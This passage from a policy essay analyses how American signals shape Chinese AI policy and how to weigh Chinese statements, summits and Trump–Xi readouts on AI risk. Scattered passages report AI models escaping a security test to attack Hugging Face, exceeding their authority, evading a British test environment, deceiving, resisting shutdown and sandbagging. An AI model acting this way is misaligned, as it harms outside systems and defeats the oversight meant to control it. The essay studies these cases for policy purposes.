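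Most of the content was also familiar from Chen's earlier statements. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes an article by Chen, probably from 2023, on cyber attacks, data leaks and "AI-driven cognitive warfare". In September 2025 Chen called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk to the country's cyber security. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises an April 2026 article in which Chen wrote about the technology contest between great powers and the use of AI in the Iran war.

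The clearest addition is the names of the two American models, which could only have come from American announcements. Chen took from the announcements that American companies could now find flaws in large numbers, and he read this news of progress as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, though he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. In describing his second risk, he did not credit Anthropic with restraint for limiting access to Mythos. A foreign company's reasons for keeping such a capability to itself and its partners may not matter to a minister who must plan for an attack.

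### The incident that Chinese testers could check

China responded much more constructively to a different American signal. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that some of its models, without being told to, had broken out of an internal security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The admission embarrassed OpenAI, so readers had little reason to suspect exaggeration.

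Chinese media treated the incident as real from the start. In *Master the swift horse of AI*, a commentary in the People's Daily, Meng (2026) called for stronger laws, standards and monitoring, and mentioned that China had already ordered work on a compulsory security standard for AI agents. Meng also proudly presented the American failure as an argument for Chinese products. According to the commentary, safety filters on several closed models had prevented engineers at Hugging Face from analysing the attack with those models, so the engineers had turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they could run themselves.

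The incident continued to receive attention in China through September, when a United Nations scientific panel published an account of it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told China Central Television that there were now real cases to investigate of risks people had once discussed mainly as hypotheticals. Officials who had dismissed loss of control as science fiction now had an example, which Jervis's account of unfamiliar dangers suggests they needed.

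By October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, had tried to reproduce such behaviour in its own tests. Hu Naying, an official at the academy, wrote in a Xinhua newspaper that under certain test conditions some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu cautioned that the incidents did not prove that AI in general was out of control or conscious, and that some of the tests were run with protections switched off that ordinary products have. Hu still recommended independent testing before release, fresh tests whenever a model gains new tools or permissions, and joint evaluations with other countries.

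There is unusually good evidence that American disclosures led the Chinese academy to look for the danger itself, which it reported finding. The academy could hardly have set out to reproduce these incidents if nobody had disclosed them, and Hu's article begins with the disclosures. It is less clear that the incidents changed policy. Earlier versions of the regulator's guidance, from 2024 and 2025, had already discussed AI escaping human control, so the incidents supported officials who were already worried.

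### Reasons closer to home

Many of these episodes also fit a simpler explanation, that Chinese leaders pursue their own aims and use American signals to justify them. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. On this view, Beijing would have built chatbots for economic growth and censored them as it censors other media, whatever Washington had said.

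The dates often support this. AI was a Chinese priority before AlphaGo's victory, rules for generated content came before ChatGPT, and Chen was warning about foreign cognitive warfare years before Mythos. Chinese officials and newspapers also choose what to repeat. A minister who wants a bigger budget can cite evidence that American models are powerful, and a newspaper that wants to promote Chinese models can cite evidence that American ones misbehave. Beijing openly rejected only the call to slow down, which helps neither of them.

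Domestic aims do not explain all of China's behaviour. China lost access to lithography machines and advanced chips against its will, and its drive to replace them closely followed American bans. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. It is also hard to explain Baidu's hurry in early 2023 without ChatGPT, or the academy's tests without OpenAI's admission. American products, bans and incidents have affected Chinese behaviour more visibly than American speeches and proposals have.

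The two explanations can both be true of one policy. An official who already wants a larger AI programme will find it easier to win the argument after AlphaGo, just as Soviet biologists could use fear of American weapons to win money for their field. The signal then affects which faction gets its way, or how soon, without giving anybody a new goal. A historian would need records of the internal debate, including what the losing side said, to detect this.

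Until such records exist, the most informative cases will be those in which an American signal conflicts with what Beijing already wants. Open models are a good example. Releasing them spreads Chinese technology abroad and may help China influence technical standards, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If Chinese regulators began to restrict open releases after reproducing more of the failures that American companies had reported, domestic convenience would be a poor explanation for the change.

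## What do Chinese statements about AI risk tell other governments?

China both sends and receives signals about AI risk. In January 2025 a Chinese vice-premier warned of a disorderly race. By November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal was discussing threats to human survival. A foreign government has to judge how much of this China's leaders believe, and must first know who made each statement.

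### Whose words count

The most authoritative Chinese statements are decisions that the Party leadership adopts collectively, such as those of a plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Xi Jinping's speeches carry almost as much weight, followed by those of the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the Party. Party publications, ministries, popular state media and individual scientists carry less authority.

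China's demand that AI always remain under human control gained a great deal of authority between 2021 and 2026, though its wording hardly changed. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, traces the demand to ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in 2021. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, treated the norms as soft law from a single ministry. In October 2023 Xi included almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which gave them the leadership's backing. He repeated them in person in July 2026.

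| Source | Example | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Party plenum** | The July 2024 decision calling for oversight of AI safety | The leadership has agreed on a goal, and officials must act on it |
| **Xi Jinping** | His speech in Shanghai in July 2026 | This is the official line, and others will repeat it |
| **Another Standing Committee member** | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | The message fits the official line, though the exact words may be the speaker's own |
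| **Party journal or newspaper** | The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 | The idea is acceptable to the Party, and its weight depends on who wrote it |
| **Ministry or regulator** | The internet regulator's AI safety frameworks | This is one body's view, which binds companies only if it becomes a rule |
| **Popular state media** | Global Times commentaries | This is what officials are content for the public to read |
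| **Individual scientists** | Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University | This is a personal view, which leaders may or may not share |

Chinese scientists can have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, so a speaker's rank doesn't fully show how much a statement matters. Sheehan points out that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives dominate the American debate. In 2021 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had briefed the Politburo on AI, argued in a co-written paper that an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people, would be catastrophic by default. *Qiushi* used similar language five years later.

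Chinese statements are also hard to translate because *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI *anquan*" can refer to a rogue model, a hacked model or a chatbot that criticises the Party. The 2024 plenum used the phrase in a passage on public safety, after food, medicines and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan inferred from this that the leadership was probably thinking of large-scale dangers to the public. An official explainer then made the meaning less clear by mentioning jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the People's Daily called for "frontier safety technology". An official from Jiangsu Province wrote that article, so it was weaker evidence than its place in the Party's main newspaper might suggest.

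Counting statements can also mislead, because officials are expected to repeat what Xi has said. Suppose a foreign analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Chinese leaders seriously fear losing control of AI, and that a warning is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. One warning raises the estimate to 46%. Three independent warnings would raise it to 77%, but if the second and third just repeat the first, the estimate should stay at 46%.

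### From Davos to *Qiushi*

Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office. He is a vice-premier and a member of the Standing Committee (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit*, 2025). He made his remarks on AI in answer to questions from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum (Cao, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, 2025). He compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. According to the official account from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), he said that "disorderly competition" would become a grey rhino, meaning an obvious but neglected threat, and held up the United Nations' work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology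 policy, he also said China would not engage in unrestrained international competition.

He warned about how countries behave. He did not say that AI itself might escape control, so the speech is better evidence that the Chinese government disliked a race between countries than that it feared AI.

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that this was a few days after the White House released its own AI plan. The full text, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Its section on safety calls for timely risk assessments and a safety framework that other countries would recognise. In his speech, Li also complained that a shortage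 of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent were holding AI back, according to *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*.

Xi went further on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He told delegates that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official translation). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes this as his first known mention of a loss of control specific to AI, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on Chinese technology. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but while discussing future technologies in general.

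Arcesati is not sure that Xi used "controllable" in the sense that Western safety researchers do. The term is an old one in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cyber security or a preference for domestic technology. She finds a better clue in his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed how prominent the passage was. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list.

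*How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) appeared in *Qiushi* in November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even pose "major security risks that threaten human survival".

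Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also covers the objections that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for anyone to slow down. The translation is also disputable, because some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The context favours the stronger meaning, since the same sentence describes AI acquiring goals of its own and, according to an earlier paragraph, advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

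The sentence on human survival is a small part of a long essay, and comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then discusses the gap between rich and poor countries and "certain countries" that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The proposed remedies include sharing safety tools, setting red lines and leaving industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon would presumably want to discuss it first, unless they thought trust was too low.

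The statement in the essay seems to have been deliberate. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November in a shorter article. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the same site had carried a commentary, *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), in which Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people now saw loss of control as a real danger rather than science fiction. Zhong Yan blamed American neglect of safety and insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

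### Fear, diplomacy or order at home

People who think Chinese leaders are sincerely worried can point out that the warnings have become more specific as the evidence has grown, even in technical documents that few foreign politicians will read. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cyber security and AI standards, wrote that AI showed a "self-accelerating trend" that included improving itself, and asked whether the speed and direction of that trend might exceed human control. It also discussed models that deceive people, resist being shut down or deliberately do badly in tests. Western safety researchers have the same concerns, and TC260 would hardly have needed so much detail just to flatter foreign diplomats. If Beijing shares these concerns, the two governments could both gain from an agreement.

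*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case and is the source of the TC260 quotations. MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would need China's cooperation, and MIRI says openly that the memo compiles Chinese statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate". The selection reflects that purpose. The scientist Zeng Yi appears in four of the thirteen entries. MIRI quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". It updated the memo a month after China's foreign ministry rejected an American call to slow down, but did not mention the rejection. The quotations are still good evidence that Chinese officials keep asking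 for international rules, though they do not show what China would give up to get them.

The omitted sentence is central to a second reading, in which talk of AI risk is mainly diplomacy. Fortune (2026) connects Xi's complaint about overstretching to the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China. If AI is a common danger and a common good, as Beijing says, then a country that hoards chips is harming everyone. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as an answer to their call. Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina forum that such countries are the real audience for these speeches. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, sees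 the organisation partly as a way to draw these countries to Chinese technology.

On this account, Beijing began to talk more about safety when Chinese models became good enough to sell abroad. Lu argues that leaders treated the safety of general models as a distant concern while China lagged, and that a country near the frontier needs to show that it understands other people's fears. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The explanation fits Xi's speech well but the *Qiushi* essay less well, because the journal's main readers are Chinese officials, and a government that wants access to cheap AI does not need to hear about human extinction.

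A third reading is that the Party mainly fears for its own hold on society. A columnist for The Straits Times suggested in September that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to "tear society apart first". Chen Yixin's essay that month fits this reading well, as does the history of Chinese regulation, which began with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and has concentrated on politically sensitive content. Employment is a newer worry. Sheehan finds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that concern about AI replacing workers has risen sharply in the past two years, and that the Party is also increasingly worried about public anxiety over it.

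*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders see the economy and China's technological position. When they feel behind, they favour growth. If that pattern holds, the tougher language on AI risk in 2026 may reflect confidence in Chinese models as much as fear of them, and it could fade if China fell behind again.

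Chinese leaders who worry about stability may also fear rogue AI. The Communist Party tries to control every powerful organisation in the country, so it has reason to dislike a system that nobody controls. If both concerns led Beijing to accept the same safeguard, an American negotiator would not need to know which mattered more. The negotiator would need to know when proposing a safeguard that protected the public but weakened the Party, such as letting independent researchers publish the failures of Chinese models.

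### What has Beijing paid for?

Speeches cost little, so a better test is what China has built, required or given up.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad. The association showed little sign of testing models itself. It is a coalition of existing bodies, its listed address is at Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

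The people behind the association are harder to dismiss. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". The association also kept its focus on catastrophic risks while other countries were losing interest. When France and India announced institutes a month earlier, neither country discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have done the same and still taken part in international discussions. The association is therefore fairly good evidence that some influential Chinese experts are sincere, but only weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

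China's rules are more informative because they show which dangers companies must spend money on. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces loss of control through the official safety frameworks. The first, in September 2024, said that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power. The second, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. These frameworks are guidance, whereas the 2023 rules on chatbots are binding, and the safety assessments under those rules mainly concern political content. If legal force is a measure of priority, the Party has put stability ahead of preventing loss of control.

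That may be changing. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to users. Together with the compulsory standard for agents that China has ordered, the guidelines could impose real costs on companies. But in July Lu judged that China still made only modest demands on the underlying models.

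On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. The announcement is somewhat more credible because the agency mainly promotes economic growth, so it has less reason than a security ministry to exaggerate the danger. But the State Council had already listed an AI law in its legislative plan for 2023. Another promise is weak evidence of China's intentions until a draft shows whether a developer would have to delay or withdraw a model that failed a test.

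Spending on AI safety would be useful evidence, but it is hard to measure. China has no single testing agency whose budget outsiders could compare with those of Britain's AISI or the American CAISI. Testing is spread across state institutes and university laboratories that also do other work. Yao and Xue helped to write a 2023 paper that asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A Chinese company would send a costly signal if it published accounts showing that it spent this much. In 2024 Sheehan found that leading Chinese AI companies had published relatively little safety research, unlike their American competitors.

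The behaviour of Chinese laboratories gives the least support to the idea that fear is driving decisions. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) celebrates the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with open weights in 2026. AsiaOne reports that in August Kimi K3 got round the limits of a British test environment. Zhipu signed international safety commitments in 2024 but now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute gives another explanation, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow solutions from the Americans who meet safety problems first.

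Companies decide whether to release their models openly, but Beijing could stop them. Xi instead encouraged open source in the same speech in which he warned about loss of control. He may think that today's models are not dangerous enough to restrict, or that the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open releases outweigh the danger. Either way, he had not yet acted on his warning by giving up something he valued, but Schaefer expects the warning to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

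This evidence suggests that Chinese concern about AI risk is real but limited. Chinese regulators have described loss of control in detail since 2024 and have begun to write rules about it, but their actions have not yet visibly slowed any leading Chinese laboratory.

### Will China slow down?

Many Americans who work on AI safety argue, in Thompson's summary, that the United States must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it cannot slow down unless China does. Since they believe China will not, they conclude that the United States cannot slow down. Thompson found that people often used this argument to defend American strategy just after admitting that they knew little about China.

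Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September 2026 that a moratorium would lose the United States its competitive edge over China, according to the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed the importance of staying ahead. The Chinese experts in the article concluded that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who did not were both trying to contain China.

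Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing an AI race to China's 2017 national plan. A defence contractor and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article. Technology companies also stood to gain from the comparison, because a government that fears falling behind is less likely to regulate them. Their interest is a reason to look at the Chinese evidence directly, though it does not show that the fear is unfounded.

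Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The *Qiushi* essay proposes many safeguards but not a pause. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering. Given these statements, China is very unlikely to slow down on its own or at an American's request.

The foreign ministry's reply reveals little about whether China would slow down in exchange for an equal American step. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay, besides calling for a slowdown, said a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. The Chinese government would have rejected that package whether it was terrified of AI or had no fear of it at all, so the reply is almost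 no evidence of which is true. No American government has publicly offered China a mutual slowdown, so there is no public record of Beijing refusing one.

The argument also assumes that both countries are competing for the same goal. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi expects AI to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge each development by whether it brings human-level AI closer. China is also well behind in computing power. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect advanced AI to emerge gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world. If so, China might lose less from a limit on the largest training runs than Americans assume, and much more from a limit on robots or factory AI. But Chinese ambitions may be changing. A leaked transcript from May 2026 suggests that DeepSeek's founder is committed to building human-level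 AI, and Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies take self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believe.

American officials have had several chances to notice that China's language on AI risk was changing too. The Communist Party plenum called for AI oversight in the summer of 2024, and that September the internet regulator described AI seeking power. In January 2025, on Trump's second day in office, Ding Xuexiang rejected unrestrained competition. Xi gave a speech on loss of control in July 2026, two months before Johnson and Bessent spoke. Costigan thinks American policymakers are inclined to dismiss such speeches, partly because so much of the text is addressed to other countries. The warnings are also easy to miss when they come in the middle of a long speech about harmony between civilisations.

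Washington would be right to discount Chinese statements about AI risk that are not backed by action, provided that it discounted hostile statements in the same way. Xi's 2018 order to occupy the "high ground" in AI and his January 2026 remarks on loss of control, for example, both came at Politburo study sessions. The best reason to give the 2018 order more weight is that China acted on it, with years of investment in chips and models. The 2026 remarks are less than a year old, and the AI law that might back them up does not yet exist.

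## What do summits and joint declarations change for allies and rivals?

Leaders can also try to give their words more weight by issuing a joint statement with another government. A joint statement shows each government that the other has accepted the same claim, and each can later hold the other to the wording. Separate statements serve both purposes poorly, even when they describe the same meeting.

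### Knowing that the other side knows

Suppose the United States and China have each discovered, in secret tests, that the next generation of AI models is too dangerous to build yet. If both pause, each gets 10. If both continue, each gets 4. A country that pauses alone gets 0, while the one that continues gets 7. Pausing together is best for both, but pausing alone is the worst result, so a country should pause only if it thinks the other probably will. If $p$ is the chance that the other side pauses, pausing is worthwhile when

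$$10p > 7p + 4(1-p), \qquad \text{so } p > \frac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

A government that has not discovered the danger will continue. Washington thinks there is only a 50% chance that Beijing has discovered it, so it puts the chance of a Chinese pause at 50% at most, and continues. Beijing reasons the same way, so neither pauses, even though both know the danger is real.

A spy might then tell Washington that Beijing has discovered the danger. Beijing would still see only a 50% chance that Washington has discovered it too, so it would continue, and Washington could work this out. A second spy could tell Beijing what Washington knows, but Washington would not know that the message had arrived. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that this problem can remain after any number of private messages, as long as each has a small chance of getting lost.

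A joint announcement removes all these doubts. Each government hears the other acknowledge the danger, and each knows that the other heard. Theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Common knowledge makes a joint pause possible here, but both countries could still continue, because neither wants to pause alone. If continuing while the other side paused were worth 12 instead of 7, common knowledge would not help. Each country would then do better by continuing, no matter what it expected the other to do, and only a penalty or a reward could change that.

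A joint declaration commits the governments that sign it only weakly. Signing makes it harder for a government to claim later that it meant something else, unless the text is vague. The text often is vague because every signatory has to accept it, so the most reluctant government can hold out for weaker language.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They also mentioned the problem of controlling such models. After the declaration, each government knew that the others had endorsed the same concern, whereas before it a worried government could suspect that the others regarded the danger as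 science fiction.

The signatories agreed on the danger but did not promise to test, delay or limit anything. The declaration was therefore little help to a government deciding whether to pause, which needs to know what the others will do.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. China took part but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that gave much less space to catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries and organisations, including China, the United States and Britain, endorsed a declaration on AI's benefits that critics found too general to mean much.

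Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, had told the summit that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. His government could still endorse the declaration because it required so little. If both supporters and opponents of international rules will sign a text, a signature is no evidence of a government's position on them. The declaration signed by the smaller group at Bletchley was more informative.

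### Vance in Paris

At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign that day was almost the opposite of Vance's, although the refusal looked like deference to the United States. Vance thought governments were worrying too much, while a British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The Prime Minister's spokesperson said he was not aware of the American reasons. Britain did join separate agreements at the summit on sustainable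 AI and cyber security.

Officials seldom admit to following an ally, so these explanations do not establish whether Britain was following the United States. The Guardian quoted a Labour MP who thought Britain had little room to be anything but "downstream of the US", and who feared that American companies might stop working with Britain's testing institute. But the speech is unlikely to have decided the British position, because diplomats had been negotiating the text for weeks. American allies such as Canada, Japan and Germany signed, so if the United States was asking its allies not to, most of them did not comply.

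In a similar case, on the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work programme that included dropping a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason and said the aim was to cut bureaucracy. The speech itself probably didn't prompt the decision, since the Commission spends months preparing these programmes, but the decision could still have been a response to Trump's election the previous November.

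### A new name for the British institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He called this the "logical next step" and said the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The government also announced a new team on criminal misuse of AI, to be run with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

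Three days is too short to plan a new team with another ministry. Hogarth's account also fits the institute's record, since from its first year the institute had tested whether models could help with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons. But these reasons explain the new team better than the new name. The promise to leave bias and free speech alone answered a complaint that American conservatives often made, as Vance had in Paris. Officials probably chose some of the wording with Washington in mind, though they were more likely reacting to the new administration than to one speech. The United States did not rename its own safety institute until June, so they were not copying an American name change.

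Britain still worried about losing control of AI after the institute changed its name. The institute's directors wrote the letter behind Burnham's warning in November 2026.

The delay of a UK bill on AI is better evidence of American influence. Ministers had planned to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024 that would have required companies to submit their most powerful models for testing. In February 2025, the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it while they sought to align with the Trump administration. The sources were anonymous, but delaying a law affects companies more than renaming an institute does.

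### Three meetings and two sets of readouts

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each government gave its own account of the results, called a readout. Only results that both sides acknowledged can be common knowledge.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Acknowledged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet; officials told reporters about possible guardrails | A new dialogue between governments on AI | Talks on AI would begin |
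| **Washington, September** | A dialogue, an incident channel and the name "super intelligence" | A dialogue and an incident channel, with no new name | The dialogue and the channel |
| **Shenzhen, November** | "Minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Cooperation on AI risks and human control, with nothing on guardrails or military decisions | A general wish to cooperate on AI |

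After the first meeting, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but did not mention AI. The list covered deals for American workers and farmers, so the omission is weak evidence that AI was unimportant in the talks. According to an article carried by To Vima, the White House presented the visit as a businesslike reset of trade, while Beijing presented it as the start of a multi-year framework for "strategic stability".

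According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Four days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments.

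The Biden administration's AI talks with China in Geneva never had a second round after Trump returned to office, which shows how easily a dialogue can lapse when a government changes. Bessent told an interviewer that Washington could talk to Beijing because "we are in the lead". Two months later, Chinese commentators attributed the same talks to America's fear of losing that lead, so each side saw the other's willingness to talk as weakness.

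### One word apart

The United States proposed the incident channel, which Bessent raised with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks, and Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept. Within a week, both governments had announced the channel. Few American signals about AI have had such a clear Chinese response, although agreeing to a channel requires very little of a government.

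*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. Both governments said they would use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording is so similar that negotiators must have worked from a common text. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

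The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The release summarised in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. Beijing could easily have used the new term, so either it never agreed to do so or it agreed only to let the Americans use it.

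The name could cause confusion because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for all AI. An official who knew only the researchers' meaning might think that a failure in an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and needed no alert. Experts have spent years trying to prevent such confusion. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terms.

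By November, China had published two official English readouts of Xi's meeting with Trump, both titled *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the longer one, from Guangming Online, Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence", while Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's shorter version leaves out Trump's remark. The two also differ on what Xi wants to guard against, which is "security risks" in the longer version and "safety risks" in the shorter. *Anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", so a reader of both English texts cannot tell which he meant.

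### What did Xi agree to in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. These are different promises. If an officer ordered an air campaign and AI then chose every target, that would satisfy the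 last but not the first.

Neither Chinese readout mentions military decisions. Xi's general call for AI to remain under human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xi had been saying the same thing for months without applying it to the armed forces.

In an earlier agreement, in November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese scholars openly treat that as settled. Sun Chenghao, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls it an "important consensus". In June 2026 he advised the two countries to build on it gradually, perhaps by extending it to other strategic weapons, and not to rush into substantive military talks. Bessent's broadest version would cover every military decision, far more than Sun thought realistic five months earlier.

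If Beijing never contradicts Bessent's account, that will only weakly confirm it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that Xi agreed to something like what Bessent described. If Xi did, Beijing would let the claim stand, say, 95% of the time. If he did not, it might still let the claim stand 70% of the time to avoid spoiling a friendly summit. Silence would then raise the outsider's estimate from 60% to 67%. A sentence confirming the agreement in a Chinese readout would have been much stronger evidence, because Beijing would be unlikely to publish a promise that Xi had not made.

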